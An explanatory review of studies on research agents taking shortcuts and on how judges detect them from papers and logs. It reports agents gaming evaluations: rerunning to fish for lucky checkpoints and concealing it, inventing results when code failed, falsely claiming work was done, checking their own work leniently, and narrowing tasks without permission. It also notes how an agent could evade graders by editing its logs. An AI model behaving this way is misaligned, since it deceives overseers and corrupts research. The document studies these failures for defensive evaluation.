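Suppose 50 firms switch to a four-day week, and 10 of them maintain their weekly output. An agent has to build a model that predicts which firms will maintain their output. The agent may use 30 of the firms to develop the model, but must keep the other 20, the test set, for measuring how well the model works. Four of the test firms maintained their output.

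| Shortcut | What the agent does | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test data | It adjusts the model until it does well on the 20 test firms | Code that uses the test firms during development |
| Flattering metric | It reports 80% accuracy, which a model that always predicts "no" would also get (16 of 20) | Other measures, such as how many of the four firms the model identified |
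| Best of many runs | It trains the same model 20 times and reports the best score as typical | 20 sets of results |
| Experiment that never ran | It describes a further test on firms in another country | No code or output for that test |
| Answer found online | It copies a published list of the firms that maintained output | The address of the page with the list |

Some of these are shortcuts only because the agent conceals them. Training a model 20 times is fine if the agent says so in the paper and gives the average score as well as the best.

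### How two systems behaved when tempted

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* makes the most direct comparison between what a judge can find in a paper and what it can find in the full record. The team first tested two 2025 systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, for leaked test data, misused metrics, selective reporting and a preference for easy benchmarks. To keep either system from relying on memory, it invented a task in which a model learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes.

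To detect leaks, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A model that has learned the rule perfectly should score only 80% or 70%, so a higher score suggests that it also learned from the test labels. The AI Scientist-v2 scored higher than that in five of 20 runs, including three at 100%. In those five runs, it had tested its models on a small sample of the data or on data it had made up, and hadn't looked at the test labels. Some of its papers didn't disclose that they used sampled or made-up data.

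To test metric choice, the team defined two equally reasonable accuracy measures and planted label errors that lowered one more than the other. Neither system consistently picked the higher figure. When the instructions listed the shape-based measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even though it gave the lower score in half of them.

Agent Laboratory's choice of benchmarks was also careless. Offered 20 datasets, it took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist-v2 did respond to difficulty, making 47% of its choices from the easiest group when the team included the best previous score on each dataset, up from 18% without the scores.

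Selective reporting was the clearest fault. Both systems run several experiments and then choose one to develop further or report. The team took sets of five experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the best development results had the worst test score. The AI Scientist-v2 never chose the experiment with the weakest development results before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Once a score has been used to choose which experiment to report, it is no longer a fair estimate of how the method will do on new data.

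### The paper alone and the full record

The team then had a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for each fault in 200 projects, half of which contained it. The judge saw either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. A false alarm is a sound project that the judge marked as faulty.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, full record | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, full record |
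|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 44% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25% | 27% |
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 52% | 42% |

With the paper alone, the judge did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Adding the working record helped with every type of fault. For selective reporting, the judge caught 67% of cases with the record and 32% without it, while wrongly flagging sound projects about as often.

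Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers report their results selectively. The judge would catch 67 of them, but it would also flag 243 of the 900 sound papers, so 78% of its flags would be wrong. That is accurate enough for deciding which papers a person should examine, but not for rejecting any.

The design of the leaked-data comparison also favours the record. Because the systems hadn't leaked test data, the team planted leaks by rewriting the code and editing the logs to match. If the papers stayed the same, nobody could have found the leaks in them, and 45.5% is about what guessing would produce. The result for selective reporting is more informative because the systems already had that fault. The paper puts the probability that chance explains any of the four improvements below one in ten million. This looks too small for 200 projects per fault, but a recalculation for selective reporting still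 gives only about one in a thousand.

Both systems and the judge date from 2025. A current judge would probably catch more, although current agents may also leave fewer obvious traces.

### InnovationEval: fishing for a good run

More recent agents also report selectively. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. The agents had no internet access. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

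Both agents made little progress and began repeating near-identical training runs. Scores vary by chance between such runs, so reporting only the best results makes even a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. When Epoch excluded the effect of the reruns and allowed for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement and Fable 5's achieved none.

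*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset separately. This inflates scores more than submitting the single best run. Suppose ten runs are equally good, and their scores on each of five datasets vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. The run with the best average will score about 0.7 points above the true level. Taking the best score on each dataset instead adds about 1.5 points, and probably no single run did that well.

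InnovationEval covers only one research problem, and people had to check the results. But the agents were recent and nobody had told them to cheat, so its findings are stronger evidence of a real problem than a planted fault would be. The transcripts show that both agents recognized that the reruns would falsely raise their scores.

Graders can sometimes expose a lucky score without the log by running the method again on new data. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that improvements shrank by two thirds on data from a later year than the one the agents had tuned on. It also estimates that telling apart the agents it tested that shared a model would take 39 to 113 runs of each. If a paper compares two methods on one run each, the difference may therefore be luck, even if the agent hid nothing.

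The record can also show when a good score comes from a loophole. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 classify 252 solutions by research agents from their code changes, version history and experiment journals. Only three still counted as novel after people reviewed the results. When agents departed from standard techniques, they were more often exploiting a weakness in the evaluation than using a new approach that worked.

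### Experiments that never ran

In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten machine-learning research tasks. In eight of them, the results came from synthetic or placeholder data. The logs showed that when its code failed to run, the agent often generated plausible numbers instead of reporting the failure, even when the instructions forbade making up results.

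Human reviewers caught some of this from the papers alone. One pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5, while the paper reported 0.65. The model judges also had the code and caught more cases. They gave the papers an average of 3.73 out of 10 for soundness, compared with 4.42 from the human reviewers. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the judges might have been stricter even without the code. The judges also produced the count of eight, and ten tasks with an early-2025 model can't show how often current agents do the same.

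*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer agents on 13 areas of computer science. Each agent wrote 39 papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored the papers without seeing their files, and then all three agents reviewed every paper with access to its files. Two of the study's authors also checked each paper against its files by hand.

| Agent | Score, paper alone | Score, with files | Papers that contradict their files | Hours of work |
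|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 13.0 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 6.8 |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 4.1 |

When only the papers were judged, Claude Code's average score was slightly above the 5.42 that the same tool gave to typical human submissions to ICLR. When the files were also available, its lead over Codex almost disappeared. Different reviewers scored the papers this time, so harsher reviewing may explain some of the drop. But harsher reviewing alone should have lowered all three scores by about the same amount, and the score for Codex, whose papers rarely contradicted their files, fell only half as much as the other two.

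Kimi Code invented results and reported comparisons with methods it had never run. It also planned the most experiments and spent the least time working. Depending on the agent, the experiments didn't match the plan or the finished paper in 18% to 33% of papers. Not all of these mismatches were shortcuts, because an agent that drops a planned experiment hides nothing if it doesn't claim to have run it.

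Expert reviewers can use the files too. *FARS* (2026), a paper on a fully automated research system, combines expert reviews with an audit of each paper's source files, because existing automated reviewers aren't designed to detect invented results.

### Answers found online or remembered

Benchmark designers often publish their questions, answers and rubrics. Search engines may then index these files, along with papers and forum posts that quote them. An agent that searches for an unusual phrase from a question can retrieve the benchmark itself. It can then copy a short answer or, if the task is to write a report, read the rubric and add a sentence for each criterion. Even an agent that isn't looking for the answer may see it in a search snippet.

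Finding some of the answers can have little effect on an agent's average score. Suppose an agent can answer 60 of 100 questions unaided and finds the answers to five random questions. It would have got about three of those right anyway, so its score rises by about two points. That could still change which of two closely matched agents ranks higher, and the five results can't be used to judge the agent's research.

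The final report may not show where the agent found an answer, since the agent can cite another page that supports it. DeepResearch Bench II, for example, penalizes citing the source article, but an agent could read that article, find the same facts elsewhere and cite those pages instead. A grader with the log could see that the agent had opened the article, and could search every retrieved page for text from the benchmark.

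Designers can block the pages they know about, but copies may appear elsewhere. Using unpublished work is safer, and it let Kirgis and colleagues give agents open web access in their shadow evaluations. InnovationEval cut off internet access instead, but this stopped working with the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra scored highest with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which its write-up never mentioned. The connection was visible in the working record because Astra had searched the starting code for "SDPO". A model that remembered the method well enough might not need to search, leaving no suspicious page or query in the record.

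Models that had memorized the paper still fell short of the original result, as did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text. Recall therefore threatens questions with short answers more than tasks that require a working implementation.

### Finding the harmful step

A complete record is useful only if the grader can find the fault in it. Wang and colleagues tested this with TELBench, a set of 1,000 research runs that each contain at least one error affecting the route to the answer. A model reads each run and marks the harmful steps.

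Four models working alone found the first harmful step in 10% to 16% of runs. With about 12 steps per run, picking one at random would succeed about 8% of the time. The team's method of tracking each claim and its support raised the models' success rate to 20% to 24%. On the 400 harder runs, no model exceeded 12% even with this method. Running the models inside general agent programs, Codex and Claude Code, gave mixed results and made DeepSeek-V3.2 worse.

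Finding any of the harmful steps was easier. Claim tracking raised the F1 score from 22–34% for models alone to 48–55%. That may be enough for some purposes, such as rejecting a result because test data leaked, which a reviewer can do without knowing where the problem began. But repairing the agent, or rewarding only its useful steps in training, requires a more exact diagnosis.

Every run in TELBench contains an error, so it can't show how often a model would report an error in a run that has none. Graders would also face runs with missing records or incomplete tool outputs, which Wang and colleagues filtered out.

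In the study, errors are relatively rare during searching, which takes up much of a typical run. They are far more common per step where the agent makes decisions and writes its final answer. A reviewer with limited time for a long log should probably start with those parts and work back to the evidence.

### Missing and misleading records

Most graders never get a complete record. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, citing the survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, report that developers seldom release the logs, intermediate outputs and random seeds (the numbers that make a random process repeatable) behind a result. Failing every paper without a record would also fail sound research by developers who keep their logs private.

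The agent may also have written the record itself. If the agent studying the 50 firms invents an accuracy of 90% and saves it in a result file, the paper and the file will agree. Zhang and colleagues gave their reviewers read-only access, which kept them from altering the files during review but couldn't show whether the agent had falsified them earlier. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, the team planted leaks and edited the logs to reveal them, but an agent able to edit its own log could remove such evidence.

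Software outside the agent's control can record every command, page visit and file change. In the case of the invented 90%, a grader could see from this log that no program had tested the model before the result file appeared. The agent could still run a program that prints a made-up number, so the grader would also have to read the code.

Checking a paper against the agent's files can also miss errors when the files are accurate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined papers in which agents had tackled open scientific problems. An obvious automatic test, searching the files for each number in the paper, accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that the agent had attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A run can produce thousands of numbers, and a misattributed number is usually among them.

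The team therefore built a checker that compares the words around a number with the labels in the result files. It certifies the number only if the match is better than for similar false numbers. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified (92%). But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the others were traceable too. A certified number is therefore probably genuine, but a lack of certification is only a reason to look more closely. A language model given the same evidence traced more numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

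The verdict on a whole paper also depends on which judge reads the record. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge grade 30 submissions with the same rubric, and it passed twice as many as the benchmark's official judge. The second judge used a different model and different software, so we can't tell from the study which of these made it more lenient.

Many logs include the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 showing that this reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced the answer. An admission is still good evidence, and Fable 5's remark about fishing leaves little doubt about the purpose of its reruns. The absence of an admission is much weaker evidence, because a model trained to avoid such remarks could keep repeating runs without explaining why. An external log would still show the same number of training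 runs, so graders should give more weight to what the agent did than to what it wrote about its reasons.

### Planting shortcuts in current agents

An experiment with current agents could show how much the working record helps judges detect shortcuts and whether it matters who keeps the record. Researchers would instruct an agent to take one of the five shortcuts and conceal it in the paper, then run the same agent on the same tasks with instructions to work honestly. Outside software would record everything the agent did in both cases. The same judges would assess each run from the paper alone, from the paper and the agent's own files, and from the paper, those files and the outside log. Using the same judges throughout would avoid the main weakness of the comparisons by Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues.

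With 100 runs for each shortcut, the researchers could estimate each detection rate to within about ten percentage points. With another 200 runs without shortcuts, they could estimate a false-alarm rate of 5% to within about three points. Zhang and colleagues spent around $9 per paper. At that rate, all 700 runs would cost about $6,300, though stronger agents and longer tasks would cost more.

If the outside log exposed many shortcuts that the agent's own files concealed, conferences and benchmark designers would have good reason to require such a log. If it added little, the files would be enough. Agents told to cheat may do so more clumsily than agents that cheat unprompted, so people should also examine some of the supposedly honest runs. Given InnovationEval's findings, at least some of those runs probably contain shortcuts too.

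## A test that combines all three methods on unsolved problems

Checks on the working record can show that an agent did the research it describes, but not whether the research was good. Experts can judge that, but need days for each paper. *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark Lee and colleagues released in October 2026, combines the approaches. Scientists choose a research direction and write down the conditions a good paper must meet. A model judge then applies those conditions to every submission, reading the agent's code and logs as well as its paper.

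### From an open question to a list of conditions

The benchmark has 15 problems from ten scientists, nearly all of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories. For each problem, a scientist took one of their own papers and proposed a follow-up that, to their knowledge, nobody had published. One problem is to find a way to train models of molecules with fewer random measurements, or "probes", per training step. Another is to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. About half of the problems, including the one on noise, are exploratory, so the agent must first decide which experiment would answer the question.

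The four-day week example shows why a fixed direction helps. Asking whether a shorter week raises output doesn't specify which workplaces to study, so the shift-work report lost marks for choosing different workplaces from the ones the rubric's author had in mind. If an economist instead asks for a follow-up that tests whether the published trials' results hold at firms that didn't volunteer, the economist can require every paper to include such firms, separate hourly from weekly output, and tie each figure to a data file. Papers that reach opposite conclusions about whether output rises can both meet these requirements.

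For full credit on the benchmark's molecule problem, agents must use a fifth as many probes without losing accuracy on any of three test sets. Nobody has achieved this, so it may not be possible. The benchmark also sets the research direction, so it tests whether agents can carry out a scientist's idea but not whether they can find a good one themselves.

The scientists first wrote two or three sentences per problem. Claude Opus 5 expanded these into a full task specification and rubrics, which the scientists then corrected line by line, making 112 edits. Some edits closed loopholes. For example, in a problem on colour perception, the draft let agents compare a theory based on the eye's colour receptors with a single rival. The final version requires five rivals and a comparison with the strongest. Other edits relaxed the requirements, for instance by accepting a paragraph on computing costs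 instead of a subsection.

Agents receive all the conditions in advance, so they can't fail because of a requirement they didn't know about. The scientists also set the conditions before seeing any submissions. This reduces a risk that arose in the shadow evaluations, where reviewers might have wanted the agent to reproduce their own paper.

### Three gates and a pass rule

An agent starts with the original paper, its code and data, and the task specification. It submits a new paper with its own code and logs, which must pass three gates:

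- *Integrity* asks whether the submission is free of invented or unverifiable claims. For example, numbers in the paper must trace to the logs, and the method described must match the code.
- *Completeness* asks whether the submission includes everything the specification requires.
- *Sufficiency* asks whether the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

Each gate has its own list of rubric items, and the judge computes the share that the submission passed:

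p = items passed / items in the gate

Under strict grading, a submission passes a gate only if p = 1. Under the looser alternative, p must be at least 0.9. A submission is *valid* if it passes all three gates under strict grading, and validity is the benchmark's main measure.

Strict grading makes most sense for integrity. With 18 integrity items, a paper that fails one has p = 17/18, or 94%, and passes under the looser rule, even if the failed item concerns a main experiment that the agent never ran.

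The judge, GPT-6 Astra, grades every submission four times. An item passes if at least three of the four judgements pass it. Grading took about 63 hours, or 28 minutes per submission, so the scientists could apply their knowledge to many more submissions than if they had read every paper themselves.

### No valid papers in 135 attempts

Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. They had web access, no time limit and, for six problems, a machine with eight GPUs. When an agent stopped, the software restarted it to review its own work, for up to five rounds. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 submissions passed each gate.

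| Agent | Integrity items passed | Other items passed | Integrity, strict | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
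| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.6% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No submission was valid, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity. Under strict grading, only one submission, from Astra, passed completeness, and none passed sufficiency. The agents still differed widely on integrity. Astra produced 11 of the 21 submissions that passed, and six agents produced none.

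Longer runs didn't help. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed the benchmark's published judgements and report a median run time of 1.3 hours for Astra and 19.5 hours for DeepSeek. Submissions that failed on integrity took longer than those that passed, but this difference disappeared once they controlled for the agent.

Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into overlapping categories:

| Integrity failure | Submissions |
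|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| The paper falsely claims completed work | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data in development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Baseline results are misreported | 15 |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

The team also examined the logs of 64 runs for three habits it had chosen in advance. In 58 runs, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then built its completeness check from the schedule instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 experimental runs complete while four planned ones were missing. In 34 runs, the agent recognized that it hadn't met a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker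 solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the task without permission.

All six runs without lenient checking came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three agents that ever passed on integrity. The audit didn't include Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the two agents that passed the most items, so it doesn't show why the best submissions fell short.

### What a score of zero means

Requiring every item to pass is a severe rule when there are many items. Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted 10,638 graded items across the 135 submissions, or about 79 per submission. Of these, 2,376 were about integrity, or about 18 per submission. An agent that passed each item independently and at the same rate would need a 99.1% pass rate to have an even chance of producing a valid paper.

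Astra passed 97.77% of its integrity items. If failures were independent, it would pass all 18 in about 67% of papers (0.9777¹⁸), close to the 73% it achieved. An agent can therefore get nearly every integrity item right and still fail the gate on more than a quarter of its papers. But Astra passed only 83.62% of the other items, so its average paper failed about ten of the remaining 61, and most of its papers were more than one failed item away from being valid.

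Grading errors also accumulate. If the judge wrongly failed 1% of items, a flawless paper would pass all 79 only 45% of the time (0.99⁷⁹). Taking a majority of four judgements removes some random errors, but not a misreading that the judge repeats every time.

Even under the looser 90% rule, at most eight of the 135 submissions (6%) could have passed all three gates. An agent can't have more papers that pass all three gates than papers that pass its hardest gate, so the table implies a maximum of four from Astra, three from Claude Opus 5.5 and one from GPT-5.6 Sol.

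A pass rule this strict is fair if every condition is necessary, but some were not meant to be. On the molecule problem, a scientist specified in an edit that cutting probes by a factor of two to five should be given partial credit "rather than automatically treated as equivalent to failed implementations". An item passes only if it gets the highest rating, so under strict grading a threefold cut apparently counts the same as no cut.

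Missing paperwork explains some of the failures. The required files or records were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. These include a timestamped plan written before the final experiments, a log for each training run, and a list of failed attempts. The plan can show whether the agent chose its measure before seeing the results, and the logs can show whether it reported only the best of many runs. But a missing plan doesn't prove that the agent was hiding something, since it may have lost the file.

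Other requirements are closer to formatting. Late in one run, Claude Opus 4.8 found that its paper listed only 17 of the 27 features its method used. It added the other ten to a table in the appendix, but the submission still failed on completeness because the specification required the complete method to come before the results.

The items on required files can't explain the zero by themselves, because all 135 submissions also failed the sufficiency gate, which excludes those items. The scientific reasons for failure varied. The judge found problems with method or protocol in 120 submissions, weak analysis or explanation in 104, and unmet scientific targets in 83.

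No person has attempted these problems under the same rules. A follow-up by an experienced research group might also fail an item or two, even if the scientist considered it publishable. Including a few such papers among the submissions would show how much of the zero is due to the agents and how much to the rule.

### Checking the rubrics against the scientists

Lee and colleagues tested the grading against the scientists' opinions. They gave follow-ups by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to the scientists who wrote the original papers, without saying which agent had written which. The scientists answered three questions about each follow-up, and the team split their answers into separate criticisms. The team then checked whether a rubric item covered each criticism and whether the judge had reached the same verdict.

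| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Covered, with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal? | 41 | 41 (100%) | 41 (100%) |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 (94%) | 104 (78%) |
| How does its quality compare with your own paper? | 73 | 55 (75%) | 35 (48%) |

The scientists wrote their conditions before seeing any of these papers, yet the rubrics covered nearly every major weakness they later found. This is good evidence that experts can supply much of their knowledge in advance. It is weaker evidence that the judge is accurate, because the comparison is based on the scientists' criticisms. A judge that marked every item as failed would have agreed with all the criticisms the rubrics covered, so the test hardly measures how often the judge fails sound work.

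Overall quality was harder to grade. One scientist objected that a paper summarized earlier research without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The judge passed the paper on both rubric items about this because it compared its method with several others, but the scientist wanted to know what those comparisons contributed to the argument. Lee and colleagues accept that such decisions still need an expert.

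### Numbers in the wrong place

Lee and colleagues describe most integrity failures as claims of work never done, mismatches between the paper and the code, or numbers that contradict the records. To find out where the unsupported numbers came from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. They traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the correct result in the agent's files. The other 53 were unsupported. The team found 47 of these in the files, but only as the value of something else, and couldn't find the other six.

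For example, one paper gave 0.045 as the error of its new method, but in the files this was the standard deviation from a different version of the experiment. Another reported a fidelity (a measure of accuracy in quantum computing) of 0.9992 for its method, but in the files this was the baseline's result. Other papers presented the result of a single run as an average of several. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the agents typically did the work and then attached some results to the wrong experiment, measure or run.

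The count of 47 out of 53 is weaker evidence for this than it seems. An agent's files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something by chance. In one of the team's tests, the software made reported numbers wrong by changing their last digits, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched an entry in the files. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 of them might still have matched.

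The altered numbers were close to real results, so numbers invented from nothing might match less often. The best evidence for misattribution comes from individual cases. A match with the fidelity of 0.9992 recorded for the baseline on the same task is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the team also put a number in this group because it matched a timing line of 1.57 seconds, when the paper had given 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum circuit. That match is almost no evidence of where the agent got the number. The study doesn't report how many of the 47 matches were as close as the fidelity example.

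### Tracing one number to its source

These chance matches are why Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker compares the words around a number with a result's label, instead of only looking for the value. It scores each match as follows:

score = shared words / √(distinct words in both × words around the number)

Suppose a number has nine meaningful words around it and a result's label has four, of which three also appear near the number. That makes ten distinct words, so the score is 3 / √(10 × 9), or 0.32. A label with no shared words scores 0.

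One of the papers reports that a measure of quantum entanglement called half-chain entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. The checker handles this number in three steps:

1. It searches the result files for values that round to 0.8749 and finds two.
2. It scores their labels. The better match, "half_chain_entropy_bits", has a recorded value of 0.87487 and scores 0.38, well above the required 0.12.
3. It repeats the search with ten false numbers between 0.8739 and 0.8759. None scores as high as the real one, so the checker certifies 0.8749.

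The third step guards against files in which many similar results have similar labels. It reduces the share of deliberately wrong numbers that the checker certifies from 18.9% to 1.3%.

Another paper reports a result of 0.1000. This value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, so a simple search would accept it. The best match is a training setting with a score of 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker doesn't certify the number. The human labellers also decided that the number came from the wrong source.

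Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. Precision was similar on submissions the team had set aside until it finalized the rules, where 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. Coverage was only 23%, and 19 of the 31 numbers the checker left uncertified in this second group were also traceable.

Combining the checker with a language model reduces false approvals. Of the labelled numbers that the team hadn't used for tuning, 52 passed both the checker and Claude Opus 5.5, and 51 of those were traceable. A grader could accept numbers that pass both and use the available human time to check the others.

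Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 99 submissions containing 14,577 numbers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's and 8% to 17% in the other seven agents'. They interpret this gap as a difference in how traceable the agents' numbers are.

That can't be the whole explanation. If 76% of Astra's numbers were certified with the usual precision, the checker must have found at least 70% of the traceable ones, about twice its overall rate. Astra probably also labels its results in words closer to those in its papers. Clear labels make research easier to check, but an agent with vague labels may report its numbers just as accurately.

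Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90% of its integrity items, yet the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in its papers. Each paper contained about 150 numbers, while the rubrics average 2.4 items on whether numbers trace to their source. The judge may have checked only a few headline results, which were correct. This remains a hypothesis, because the team looked at uncertified numbers by hand and found that some were traceable.

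### Work never done or work misreported

The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest, because a false claim of completed work can be small. One paper reported ten runs with different random seeds, but the agent had done nine. Another reported 400 passes through the training data, but the logs show 320. Both papers describe work that never took place, as Lee and colleagues say, but most of the work behind them was real, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue.

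The results for individual rubric items were also mixed. Items on whether the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, and those on whether the agent had done the work it claimed failed 26% of the time. Items on hard-coded values failed only 1% of the time, which suggests that crude faking was rare. Items on selective reporting failed 5% of the time, but this low rate is less reassuring because model judges often miss selective reporting even when they have the full record.

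A study of numbers also misses false claims that contain no numbers. For example, an agent might write that it repeated an experiment under different conditions and found "similar results" when it never ran the second experiment. The finding that most unsupported numbers appear somewhere in the files is therefore weak evidence about how often agents describe experiments they never ran.

Neither study measures how serious the errors are. Changing "ten" to "nine" would probably leave a paper's conclusion intact, but attributing a fidelity figure to the baseline that produced it might reverse the conclusion. Researchers could use the logs to correct each false statement, then ask a scientist whether the conclusion still holds. This would show which of the 68 submissions with false claims of completed work need only a correction and which have no result left.

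The errors might also show whether the agents were merely careless, since careless mistakes should hurt a paper's argument about as often as they help it. If 31 or more of the 47 misplaced numbers made the agent's method look better, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Neither team reports how many did.

Better record-keeping would prevent some of the errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting numbers into papers directly from the result files, so that agents don't retype them. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. A ledger makes each number quick to check, but an agent can still link a number to the wrong run, and claims without numbers need a different check.

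### When the judge is also the best agent

GPT-6 Astra judged all the submissions and also wrote the highest-scoring ones, so it may have favoured its own work. Lee and colleagues chose it as the judge because it was more consistent than Claude Opus 5.5, though consistency doesn't show that a judge's verdicts are right. Both models judged 52 submissions four times each. Astra gave 86.5% of them the same overall grade every time, compared with 57.7% for Opus.

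Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5 as the second judge. The table shows the average share of integrity items that each judge marked as failed.

| Developer of the agent | Submissions | Failed by GPT-6 Astra | Failed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

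Both judges put the three groups in the same order. Since a Claude model also ranked OpenAI's agents first, Astra's possible bias can't fully explain their lead. The size of the lead is less certain, because the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents shrank from 13.2 points to 6.8. Opus was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, as it would be if it favoured its own family, but with only 30 submissions this pattern could be due to chance.

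The pass rates changed much more than the order. Astra had passed six of the 30 submissions on integrity. Opus passed 12, consisting of five of Astra's six and seven of the 24 that Astra had failed. If those rates held across the whole benchmark, Opus would pass roughly 50 of the 135 submissions on integrity, compared with Astra's 21, though this estimate is rough because the sample is small.

Even the finding that no submission was valid may depend on the judge. In Lee and colleagues' consistency test, Opus judged each of the 52 submissions four times. Its verdicts varied on whether 11 of them passed both integrity and completeness, and on whether one passed all three gates. Opus must therefore have found that one submission valid at least once, whereas Astra never passed any of the 52 on both integrity and completeness.

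The broad result is more reliable than the exact figures. Under either judge, most submissions probably contain at least one claim that the records don't support, and OpenAI's agents make fewer such claims than the others. The number checker, which doesn't use a language model, also ranked OpenAI's two agents first, although it covered only four of Astra's submissions.

Nobody has established which judge is closer to the scientists' own standards. The two judges disagreed on 438 items in the regrading, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues didn't have anyone decide which judge was right. If the scientists settled a random 100 of these disagreements, they could estimate how often each judge was right across all 438 to within about ten percentage points.
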